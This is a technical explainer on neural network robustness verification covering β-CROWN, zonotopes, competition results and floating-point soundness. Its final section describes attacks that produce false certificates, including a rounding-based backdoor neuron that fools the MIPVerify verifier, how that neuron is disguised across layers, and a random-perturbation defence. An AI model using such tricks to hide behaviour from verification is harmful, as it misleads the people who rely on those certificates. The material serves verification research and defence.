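In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman and colleagues (2019) placed these methods in one framework and computed the best bounds any of them could reach. The computations took more than 22 CPU-years. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, even these bounds closed little of the gap between the robustness that verifiers could certify and the upper limit on robustness found by attacks.

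### Branch and bound with β-CROWN

One way past this limit is to split the problem by the sign of an unstable neuron's input. In the example, splitting on z2 gives two cases:

- If z2 ≥ 0, then h2 = z2 exactly. With α = 1 for the other neuron, the margin is at least z1 − z2 + 2.4 = 2.4 + 2·x2, which is never below 0.4.
- If z2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0. With α = 0, the margin is at least 2.4.

The smaller of the two bounds is 0.4, the exact minimum. The exact method needed four cases because it fixed the signs of both neurons, but here z1 stays relaxed throughout.

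Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. It bounds each subproblem, discards the ones it certifies, and splits the rest again. Once it has split on every unstable neuron, no relaxation is left, so the method is complete.

A split also restricts the inputs. The condition z1 ≥ 0, for example, cuts off a corner of the square, and the dual-norm formula no longer gives the minimum over what remains. β-CROWN solves this by adding the condition to the linear function with a multiplier β, which can be any number from 0 upwards. Suppose that the verifier splits on z1 instead of z2. In the half where z1 ≥ 0, h1 equals z1, and the bound is again 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 + 1.65, with a minimum of −0.1 over the full square. Since z1 is never negative in this half, subtracting β·z1 can only lower the function there, so the result is still a valid bound:

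margin ≥ 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 + 1.65 − β(x1 + x2).

Setting β = 0.25 removes x1 and raises the minimum over the full square to 0.15. In the other half, β = 0.75 raises the minimum from −0.6 to 0.15. The verifier can therefore use the split while minimizing over a simple box. It optimizes β and α together by gradient ascent.

Splitting on neuron z2 gives the exact answer, but splitting on z1 gives 0.15, no better than α-CROWN without a split. The table compares the methods on the example. Its last column shows how large the L-infinity ball around (1, 0) can be before each method fails to certify class A.

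| Method | Lower bound on the square | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −0.6 | 0.70 |
| CROWN | −0.1 | 0.97 |
| α-CROWN | 0.15 | 1.07 |
| Split on z2 | 0.4 | 1.20 (exact) |

### Clipping the subproblems

A split condition can also shrink the box. In the half where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the existing bounds x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ −1 imply that x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 0. On this smaller box, z2 lies in [0, 2], so the second neuron becomes stable. The margin is then exactly 2.4 − z2, which is at least 0.4, so this half needs no further split.

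Clip-and-Verify (2025) adds this kind of reasoning to α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines the methods above. It removes parts of the input region that need no further work and tightens the intermediate bounds for the rest. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the tool's developers report reductions of over 50% in problem size and running time for neural Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controller keeps a system stable.

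Reducing the number of subproblems can save little time or even increase it. For 40 stability properties, Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a page of collected results, lists 142.3 million subproblems for α,β-CROWN and 5.3 million with the most thorough form of clipping, but verification time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On networks that predict quantities for databases and video streaming, Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP* shows that the same form halved the number of subproblems but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. A form of clipping that requires less computation left more subproblems but took only 1,194 seconds.

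### From layers to general computation graphs

Zhang and colleagues described CROWN for networks in which each layer feeds only the next. Many modern networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The auto_LiRPA library extends linear bounds to any computation graph, that is, any network of operations without loops. Each type of operation needs only a rule for bounding its output by linear functions of its inputs. The library visits the operations in reverse order, passing coefficients back from each one to its inputs. Where one value feeds several operations, the library adds the coefficients from all of them.

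This addition lets the two paths around a residual connection cancel. For example, if y = x − 0.5·ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 3], IBP bounds the two terms separately and gives [−2.5, 3]. With the upper line for the ReLU, y is at least x − 0.375(x + 1) = 0.625·x − 0.375, whose minimum is −1. With the lower line at α = 1, y is at most 0.5·x, whose maximum is 1.5. The linear bounds therefore give the exact range, [−1, 1.5].

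The library runs on graphics processors. It supports convolutions, pooling, recurrent networks and transformers, according to the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues. Transformers also need relaxations for products and softmax, which are harder to bound than a ReLU. The GenBaB extension lets branch and bound split on smooth functions, which lack a ReLU's two linear pieces.

### Tighter bounds for Euclidean balls

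Linear bounds work much worse when the perturbation set is an L2 ball. The l and u of a layer's neurons form a box, and the lines must be valid everywhere in it. A box around a ball in n dimensions reaches √n times as far from the centre as the ball does, or about 32 times for n = 1,000. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that L2 balls are becoming more important because researchers increasingly study changes to a network's internal representations, where Euclidean distance is the natural measure.

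SDP-CROWN (2025) reduced the problem by adding an axis-aligned ellipsoid. But a weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid, and an axis-aligned one that encloses the tilted one can be far too wide in some directions. Chiu and colleagues instead keep the tilted shape, which is the image of the previous layer's set under the weight matrix. For the first layer, this is exactly the set of values the neurons can take. For later layers, the only error in this shape comes from earlier layers.

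The difficulty is finding lines that hold over a tilted ellipsoid. This requires a number at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of a matrix M, which depends on the weights and on multipliers that change at every optimization step. Enforcing the exact condition each time would be too slow. The new method uses an upper limit that is easy to compute:

largest eigenvalue of M ≤ the largest value, over all rows i, of M_ii + Σ_{j≠i} (s_j/s_i)·|M_ij|.

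The limit holds for any positive numbers s_i, so we can use gradient ascent to choose them to make it as tight as possible. In convolutional layers, most entries of M are zero, which speeds up the calculation further.

The table shows the share of test images that each method certified and its average time per image. Methods with branching had a limit of 150 seconds. The last column is the share of images on which the attacks failed, and no verifier can certify a larger share.

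| Network and L2 radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching | Attacks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 3% (2 s) | 29.5% (109 s) | 42% (8 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 0% (2 s) | 2.5% (147 s) | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 32/255 | 0.5% (3 s) | 12.5% (122 s) | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) | 63.5% |

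On the second network, a better enclosure without branching certified 36 times as many images as β-CROWN, in about 3% of the time. The gains were much smaller on networks trained to respond only weakly to changes in their input, where SDP-CROWN's bounds were already fairly tight. On those networks, the new method without branching added 2 to 11.5 percentage points.

### Results from the 2026 verification competition

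The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs the field's leading tools once a year on cloud machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,373 instances in the main track. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit.

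α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which solved 3,108, came a close second. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines linear bounds with optimized slopes, zonotopes and its own branch-and-bound solver.

Another entry, SuperSimple, shows how much branching contributes. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without branching. It produced 544 proofs, just over a quarter of α,β-CROWN's total, though it ran without a graphics processor.

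| Benchmark | Network | Instances | SuperSimple, proofs | α,β-CROWN, proofs | α,β-CROWN, counterexamples | Left open by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 300 ReLU units, 5 inputs | 186 | 54 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 128 ReLU units, 30 inputs | 1,080 | 161 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Malware classification | up to 1.5 million parameters | 150 | 120 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
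| CIFAR-100 | up to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 0 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Certified training | seven-layer convolutional networks | 60 | 0 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

SuperSimple scored zero on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which built these benchmarks, removed the images that CROWN alone could certify. On the malware networks, by contrast, branching added only one proof.

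ACAS Xu contains the aircraft networks that Reluplex first verified. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for each of the first 14. Splitting the input box is very effective here because the networks have only five inputs. Agate, an early-stage tool that combines IBP with such splitting, proved 85 properties, more than SuperSimple proved with tighter bounds and no splitting. Agate proved no properties of the malware networks, which have about 4,000 inputs.

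Some instances encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much as the NP-hardness proof does. Four tools solved all 100 of these instances.

The certified-training benchmark is difficult because it deliberately includes images that α,β-CROWN had failed to decide in an earlier test. That test covered six networks with 10,000 images each, allowed 1,000 seconds per image, and left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided. A wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 had the worst result, with 60.28% of images certified and 14.33% undecided. Its true robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 74.6%, and much of the uncertainty comes from the verifier.

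A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the main track, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. These properties covered changes to anywhere from one pixel to all pixels, and the time limits averaged 20 minutes. But no tool proved any of the 45 properties of traffic-sign networks with under two million parameters. These networks round intermediate values to −1 or +1, so their outputs change abruptly.

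Two small vision transformers were also hard to verify. They classify CIFAR-10 images, have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and use batch normalization instead of the usual layer normalization. At ε = 1/255, with 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark has almost no false properties, so it offers little chance to catch a tool that wrongly reports a proof.

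## Zonotopes

Zonotopes share features with both earlier methods. Like IBP, they pass forward through the network once, layer by layer. Like linear bounds, they record how different neurons depend on the same inputs. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + Ge, with every e_i between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and each column of the matrix G is a generator, a vector along which the point can move in either direction. The e_i are unknowns that vary independently of one another. An L-infinity ball is a zonotope with one generator per coordinate. An L2 ball is not a zonotope, so the method has to enclose it in a larger set.

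### Shared unknowns

In the running example, the input square is x1 = 1 + e1 and x2 = e2. The first layer then gives

- z1 = 1 + e1 + e2,
- z2 = 1 + e1 − e2.

Both formulas contain the same e1, so it cancels when we subtract them, leaving z1 − z2 = 2·e2. The radius of this difference is exactly 2, whereas IBP gives 4.

An affine layer turns the zonotope c + Ge into (Wc + b) + (WG)e. This is the exact set of outputs, so any number of affine layers adds no error. The interval for neuron i is c_i plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in row i of G. The rotating system that made IBP's box grow by 20% per step is affine, so a zonotope can track it exactly, but it needs one more generator at every step because each new input adds an unknown.

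### The rule for an unstable ReLU

A stable ReLU adds no error. No zonotope exactly matches the bent graph of an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u], so the method encloses the graph between two parallel lines.

Let λ be the slope of these lines, with λ between 0 and 1. The difference ReLU(z) − λz is −λl at the left end of the interval, 0 at the bend and (1 − λ)u at the right end, with straight segments in between. It therefore ranges from 0 to the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u. Raising λ increases the first of these and decreases the second, so the gap between the lines is smallest when the two are equal. This gives

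- λ = u/(u − l),
- gap = −ul/(u − l).

Let μ = −ul/(2(u − l)) be half the gap. The output is then

h = λz + μ + μ·e_new,

where e_new is a new unknown that gives the position between the two lines. This is the rule in DeepZ, the verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. They derived the slope by minimizing the area between the lines, which is the gap multiplied by u − l.

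In the example, both hidden units have l = −1 and u = 3, so λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.375:

- h1 = 1.125 + 0.75·e1 + 0.75·e2 + 0.375·e3,
- h2 = 1.125 + 0.75·e1 − 0.75·e2 + 0.375·e4.

Subtracting them gives h1 − h2 = 1.5·e2 + 0.375·e3 − 0.375·e4, which is never below −2.25. The margin is therefore at least 2.4 − 2.25 = 0.15, which certifies the claim.

Zonotope bounds on individual neurons can be looser than IBP bounds. The zonotope formula for h1 allows values from −0.75 to 3, although a ReLU never returns a negative number, while IBP gives the exact interval [0, 3]. Zonotopes bound the margin more tightly than IBP only because they keep the relation between h1 and h2. A verifier can compute both kinds of bound and use the tighter interval for each neuron.

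DeepZ also bounds tanh and the sigmoid between parallel lines. The lines' slope is the smaller of the function's slopes at the two ends of the interval, which can be close to zero. For tanh on [−2, 2], the slope is 0.07 and the new unknown accounts for about 85% of the output's width, so the approximation loses most of the output's dependence on the input.

### Parallel lines and free slopes

The bound of 0.15 equals the one α-CROWN finds with α = 0.75. To minimize the margin, we set e3 to −1 and e4 to 1. This gives h1 = 0.75·z1 and h2 = 0.75(z2 + 1), which are the lower and upper lines of the linear bound. The upper line always has slope u/(u − l), and since the zonotope's lines are parallel, the lower line must have that slope too. DeepZ therefore amounts to a linear bound with α fixed at u/(u − l), as in Fast-Lin. Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with Fast-Lin on a handwritten-digit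 network with 610 hidden units and found that they were equally precise and that DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster.

Changing λ gives another valid zonotope but moves both the lower and upper lines. For λ = 1, the example's lines are z and z + 1, and the gap between them grows from 0.75 to 1. For λ = 0, the lines are 0 and 3, which is the IBP interval. With linear bounds, the lower slope can change without moving the upper line, and it can differ for each margin. This freedom usually helps on larger networks, as CROWN's advantage over Fast-Lin showed.

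Zonotopes have the advantage of producing a single set that contains all the logits together in one forward pass. Each margin then requires only subtracting one row of the result from another, whereas CROWN runs a backward pass for each margin and for the neurons in every layer after the first. The output set can also be passed directly to another computation.

### From AI2 to DeepPoly

Zonotopes came to neural networks from abstract interpretation, a technique for proving properties of programs by running them on sets of values. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied the technique to networks, representing the sets as boxes, zonotopes or general polyhedra. In one example, a box enclosing four points contained nine points with whole-number coordinates, while a zonotope enclosing the same four contained seven and a polyhedron five. General polyhedra are the most precise of the three,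 but the number of constraints they need can grow exponentially.

AI2 handled a ReLU by cutting the zonotope in two where the neuron's input is zero. It set that neuron to zero in the negative half and enclosed both halves in one new zonotope. This loses precision twice, because half a zonotope is usually not a zonotope and neither is the union of two. The enclosing step is also slow. To reduce the loss, AI2 could keep up to 128 zonotopes at once, and it proved stronger properties with even two than with one.

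The main experiments modeled changes in lighting by letting every pixel above a brightness threshold become brighter, independently of the others. For an image of the digit 8 with 84 such pixels, this allows more than 10^1154 images in ordinary computer arithmetic, and AI2 covered them all in a single run. AI2 proved properties of convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. On fully connected networks with at least 1,200 neurons, it took minutes, while Reluplex took hours.

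Gehr and colleagues also tested a defended network against FGSM, an attack that adds a multiple of one fixed noise pattern to the image. For one image, they proved that no multiple up to 0.3 would succeed. The altered images lie on a line segment, which is a zonotope with one generator, so the proof covers far fewer images than an L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 contains.

DeepZ replaced the cutting and merging with the parallel lines. It also rounds its coefficients outwards, so that the computer's rounding errors cannot make a bound too tight. The table shows the share of 100 test images that DeepZ certified on large networks. These networks were all trained with DiffAI, which, like IBP training, makes a network easier to certify.

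| Network | Hidden units | ε | Certified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST, residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

On the first network, the time rises with ε because a larger ball makes more neurons unstable, and each one adds a generator.

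The next year, the same group stopped using parallel lines in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019). Its method, DeepPoly, bounds each unstable ReLU with the same pair of lines as CROWN, and the area rule chooses either 0 or z as the lower line. Using both lower lines would be tighter, but substituting them through a sum with p positive terms would produce 2^p lower bounds.

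In the DeepPoly paper's worked example, the extra freedom gives a tighter bound than DeepZ. Two inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The first hidden layer computes ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2), and the second contains a ReLU of their sum. The margin is the output of that ReLU plus 1. DeepPoly proves that the margin is at least 1, which is its exact minimum, while the DeepZ rule proves only that it is at least 0.25. The sum is never negative, but the zonotope includes values down to −1, so DeepZ treats the second-layer ReLU as unstable and adds error that DeepPoly avoids.

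DeepPoly was also the first verifier to prove robustness to rotations that interpolate between pixels. One set of bounds for the whole range of angles was too loose, so Singh and colleagues divided the range into small pieces and proved robustness for each piece separately. The proofs included rotations of images whose pixels had already changed slightly.

### More generators, more computation

A zonotope with q generators takes about q times as much arithmetic as IBP. It has one generator for each input coordinate that can vary, plus one for each unstable neuron in the layers processed so far. If almost every neuron in m layers of n neurons is unstable, q approaches mn and the total arithmetic reaches m²n³, the same order as CROWN. The saving over CROWN is large only if most neurons are stable. In a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, for example, the unstable neurons would add 500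 generators if one neuron in twenty were unstable, compared with 10,000 if all were.

Order reduction limits this growth by lowering a zonotope's order, which is its number of generators divided by its number of dimensions. It replaces several generators with a box around their combined effect, and the box needs only one generator per dimension. The result is still sound because the new zonotope contains the old one. A common method, from Antoine Girard (2005), boxes generators that are short or nearly parallel to an axis, since a box fits them closely.

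The cost is that the boxed generators no longer link the neurons, as in IBP. In the running example, the hidden layer has four generators, written here as (effect on h1, effect on h2):

- e1: (0.75, 0.75),
- e2: (0.75, −0.75),
- e3: (0.375, 0),
- e4: (0, 0.375).

Boxing e2, e3 and e4 together leaves three generators and keeps the bound on the margin at 0.15. Boxing e1 with e3 and e4 instead also leaves three, but lowers the bound to −1.35, because e1 no longer cancels. e1 and e2 score the same under Girard's criterion, which depends only on their shape and not on the margin.

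### Error growth over depth and repeated steps

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, avoid generators by changing the network. They train it as a difference g − h of two subnetworks whose outputs never fall when an input rises. Over a box of inputs, g − h is at least g at the lowest corner minus h at the highest corner, and at most g at the highest corner minus h at the lowest. Two forward passes therefore give both bounds. IBP gives the same bounds for such a network.

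These networks each have a single input, which varies by 0.05 in either direction. The table compares several methods on the same weights, showing how many times wider each method's output interval was than the range found by sampling.

| Layers | IBP | Zonotope | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

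IBP does unusually well on the deeper networks because of their special design. In the other columns, α-CROWN uses free slopes to remove nearly all the excess width that zonotopes and CROWN accumulate with depth. On the eight-layer networks, α-CROWN took about 80 times as long as CROWN.

Zonotopes performed much worse when a network repeatedly received its own output. Fingerhut and colleagues tested this with separate, ordinary networks that predict the water levels in two connected tanks one time step ahead, and ran 60 trials at each depth. The zonotope for one step, after order reduction to 20 generators per dimension, became the input set for the next. The true set of water levels shrank by a factor of more than 10,000.

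With three layers, the zonotope was 1.3 times too wide at first and 4.3 times too wide after 33 steps. With eight layers, its median size passed one million after 11 steps and reached about 3 × 10^37 after 30. But the size varied greatly between trials and stayed below 10 in 19 of the 60.

Order reduction did not cause the divergence. Raising the limit from 20 to 200 generators per dimension made the zonotopes about ten times smaller after 20 steps, but did not change the median step at which they became more than 100 times too wide. The activation functions are a more likely cause. For a ReLU with inputs between −r and r, the new generator has size r/4, so a wider input produces a larger error, which widens the input to the next step. If the network's layers amplify this error faster than the true set shrinks, the enclosure becomes too wide to be useful.

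The mixed-monotone network's bounds stayed close to the true set throughout. However, this comparison changes both the network and the method. The tank system also suits the design, because a higher starting level never leads to a lower level later. Like IBP training, the approach cannot certify an existing model.

### Tracking the difference between two runs

Some claims compare two computations, such as that a compressed network gives the same answer as the original, or that a language model's early answer matches its full-depth one. Bounding the two computations separately can give very loose bounds. If two copies of the example network receive the same input, each copy gets its own new unknown for h1. The bounds on the difference between the two values of h1 are then −0.75 and 0.75, although the difference is always 0.

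A differential zonotope adds a third zonotope, which encloses the difference Δ between the two runs. Suppose that the runs have values x and y before an affine layer, with weights W1 and W2 and biases b1 and b2. The new difference is

W1·Δ + (W1 − W2)·y + (b1 − b2).

For identical copies with the same input, this stays at 0. The method also bounds the effect of a ReLU on the difference directly. ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) always lies between 0 and x − y, so a ReLU never enlarges a difference. The argument for the exact minimum of 0.4 in the running example used the same fact, applied to two neurons instead of two runs.

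The tool VeryDiff (2025) used differential zonotopes to compare two networks with the same layers but different weights. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) adapted them to one network with two nearby inputs. The aim was to prove robustness for every pair of inputs in a large region at once, instead of around one chosen input.

They first had to describe all such pairs with a zonotope. For an input coordinate with centre c and radius r, they write

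- x = c + (r − ε/2)·p + (ε/2)·s,
- y = c + (r − ε/2)·p + (ε/2)·t,

where p, s and t are unknowns between −1 and 1. These formulas cover exactly the pairs in the interval that differ by at most ε. Simpler choices fail. Using the same unknowns for both inputs would force x to equal y, which is unsound. Separate unknowns would let them differ by the full width of the interval, and setting y to x + ε·s would let y leave the interval.

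No useful classifier is robust everywhere, because two inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close. The claim therefore covers only confident answers, which are those with a softmax probability above a threshold τ. In the asymmetric version, no input within ε of a confidently classified input may be classified differently. The symmetric version is weaker because it applies only when both inputs are confidently classified.

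If the confidence is above τ, the top logit leads every other by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 for τ = 0.9. For every ordered pair of different classes, the verifier uses linear programming to check whether any values of the unknowns allow both leads. If no values do so for any pair, the verifier has proved the claim. Otherwise, it splits the range of an unknown in half and tries again. The number of checks grows with the square of the number of classes.

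Athavale and colleagues tested their tool, TwoSafe, with a limit of two hours per query. The previous method had handled networks with up to 15 ReLU units.

| Network | ReLU units | Inputs | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classification | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved, 58 s |
| Particle classification | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
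| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved, 11 s |

The activity-recognition network was the largest but needed no splitting for any of its proofs. Its training had penalized large weights, which makes verification easier. The aircraft network needed up to 168,798 splits, even though the claim covered only part of its input space. The aircraft proofs may also guarantee nothing, because the claim is trivially true if no input in the region reaches the confidence threshold. The tool found a sufficiently confident input for every other network, but not for this one.

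## What the soundness guarantee covers and where it can fail

Interval, linear and zonotope bounds enclose a network's values in different shapes, but the same short proof shows that all three are sound. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and correct code, and researchers have produced false certificates by breaking these assumptions.

### The theorem and its proof

The network is a sequence of steps f_1, …, f_L, where f_L outputs the margins of the chosen class a over every other class. The method starts from a set E_0 that contains the perturbation set S. At step k, a rule turns E_{k−1} into a set E_k. The rule is sound if E_k contains f_k(v) for every v in E_{k−1}.

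**Theorem.** If every rule is sound and every margin is positive throughout E_L, the network chooses a for every input in S.

The proof is by induction on the steps:

1. Take any x in S. Since E_0 contains S, it contains x.
2. Suppose that the network's values at x after k−1 steps lie in E_{k−1}. Since the rule for step k is sound, the values after k steps lie in E_k.
3. It follows that the margins at x lie in E_L, where all of them are positive. Logit a therefore exceeds every other logit at x.

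For IBP and zonotopes, the sets E_k are the boxes and zonotopes themselves. CROWN's lines connect several layers, so its E_k is the set of all lists, each made up of an input and one value for every neuron up to layer k, that satisfy all the lines so far. If the true values at x satisfy the lines of the earlier layers, then the l and u computed from those lines are valid at x. The lines for the next layer are then valid too, and the induction continues as before.

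The proof does not require the enclosures to be tight, and a high lower bound is not evidence of soundness. If a bug raised IBP's lower bound in the running example from −0.6 to 0.5, the verifier would certify a true claim, but the bound would be invalid because it exceeds the true minimum of 0.4. The same bug could certify a false claim on another network.

The theorem applies to a real system only under these conditions:

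- The network in the proof is the one that runs, with the same weights and operations.
- E_0 contains every input that matters to the user.
- The verifier and the running network both compute with exact real numbers.
- The verifier's code follows the rules correctly.
- Every margin is strictly positive, so that no competitor ties with a.

If E_0 leaves out relevant inputs, the certificate is still true. Failures of the other conditions can make it false.

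### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers represent most real numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant binary digits, and round the result of each operation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) applies the standard model of this rounding error to neural networks. In this model, a computed sum equals the exact sum times 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most u. The constant u is about 10^−16 in 64-bit arithmetic, 6 × 10^−8 in 32-bit arithmetic, 0.0005 in float16 and 0.004 in bfloat16.

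Rounding can turn a positive margin into a tie. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both round to 20. The chosen token then depends on how the code breaks ties.

The order of addition also affects the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20 gives 0, because 2020 is too small to change 10^20. Subtracting first gives the correct result, 2020. Parallel hardware can group the terms of a sum in many ways, so the same network can produce different logits on different machines.

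### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found false certificates for ordinary trained networks. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, in three steps:

1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the point in the perturbation set with the smallest margin, which was now close to zero.
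3. They repeatedly changed that point's pixels by up to 2 × 10^−7, keeping changes that lowered the margin, until rounding errors made the network choose another class.

Jia and Rinard tried this attack on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing convolutions in the PyTorch library. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The success rate was 50% with the Winograd algorithm, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, and 13% to 28% with the others. These rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary certificates fail, because Jia and Rinard had moved each image to the edge of what MIPVerify could certify.

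CROWN's looser bounds gave it some accidental protection. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. To get a false certificate from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to build a special network. One class had a constant score of 10^−7, and the other's score came from a ReLU whose input never exceeded zero in exact arithmetic. CROWN correctly proved that this ReLU would output zero in exact arithmetic, but when the network ran, rounding errors pushed the ReLU's output above 10^−7.

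Claiming a slightly smaller radius than the verified one does not solve the problem of rounding errors, because an attacker who designs the network can scale its scores to make the effect of these errors as large as they want.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues used this freedom to hide a backdoor. Their network contains a neuron that computes ReLU(ωB − ω + 1), where B lies between 0 and 1 and ω is at least 2^54. When B = 1, the exact result is 1, which the running network gets because it adds the 1 last. MIPVerify's solver lost the 1 to rounding, so the neuron appeared to be always off.

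They used the neuron as a switch in an MNIST classifier. When the top-left pixel exceeded 0.05, the network answered with the digit after the one it would otherwise have chosen. Every test image was within ε = 0.1 of an image that triggered the switch, so the true error rate under attack was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

A weight as large as ω would look suspicious, so Zombori and colleagues also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. For ω = 2^54, this reduces typical weights to about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2 with 50. The disguised switch still fooled MIPVerify in at least 92% of networks with each of the three solvers they tested.

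Their defence is to change every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11% but stopped the two huge terms from cancelling. About half the time, the change disables the switch. Otherwise the switch still works, but the verifier can detect it. In one such network, MIPVerify did so for 98.3% of test images. A user who deploys the altered network is therefore either protected or very likely to be warned.

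Murray showed that even a loose method with machine-checked code can give false certificates. Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates with exact fractions. For each margin, it computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change as the input moves. It certifies an L2 ball of radius ε if each margin at the ball's centre exceeds its Lε. Murray found false certificates for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, but their radii were too small to matter in practice. For networks running in float16 and bfloat16, some of the radii were large enough to matter.

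### Outward rounding and its price

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as DeepZ does. The bounds become slightly looser and take more work to compute, but they are certain to contain the exact result.

However, the deployed network rounds intermediate results, so its output can fall outside a bound that is sound for exact arithmetic. Suppose a verifier evaluates 10^20 − 10^20 + 2020 from left to right. No step needs rounding, so its interval is [2020, 2020]. A network that adds 2020 before subtracting 10^20 loses the 2020 to rounding and outputs 0.

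To cover the deployed network, the verifier must also allow for that network's rounding errors. When a neuron adds n products directly, the error is at most about n·u times the sum of their absolute values, so widening the interval by this amount makes it valid for any order of addition. For the backdoor neuron with ω = 2^54, the allowance is about 12, so the verifier could no longer prove that the switch stays off.

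The rounding allowance is larger for wider layers and lower-precision arithmetic. For 4,096 products in 32-bit arithmetic, it is about 0.02% of the sum of absolute values. In bfloat16, the number of products times the unit roundoff, n·u, is 16, so the formula gives no useful bound unless the hardware adds the products in a wider format.

The certificate holds for the deployed network if the lower bound on the margin exceeds the sum of the two logits' total allowances. If the running example uses bfloat16 throughout, rounding changes logit A by at most 0.03 and logit B by at most 0.008. α-CROWN's bound of 0.15 is well above their sum of 0.038, so class A still wins everywhere in the square.

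Such a guarantee applies only to the implementations that the error analysis covers. The formula for direct sums, for instance, does not cover Winograd convolution, which combines the inputs differently. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover. Using exact fractions in the verifier would not remove this limit, since Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that runs networks in exact arithmetic.

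### Quantized networks

Quantization replaces a network's weights and neuron values with small integers to save memory and computation. Integer addition is exact unless it overflows, so the order of addition does not matter. Jia and Rinard suggested using quantization to make the running network match the verifier's model. But rounding the weights and values creates a different network, so a certificate for the original does not automatically apply to it.

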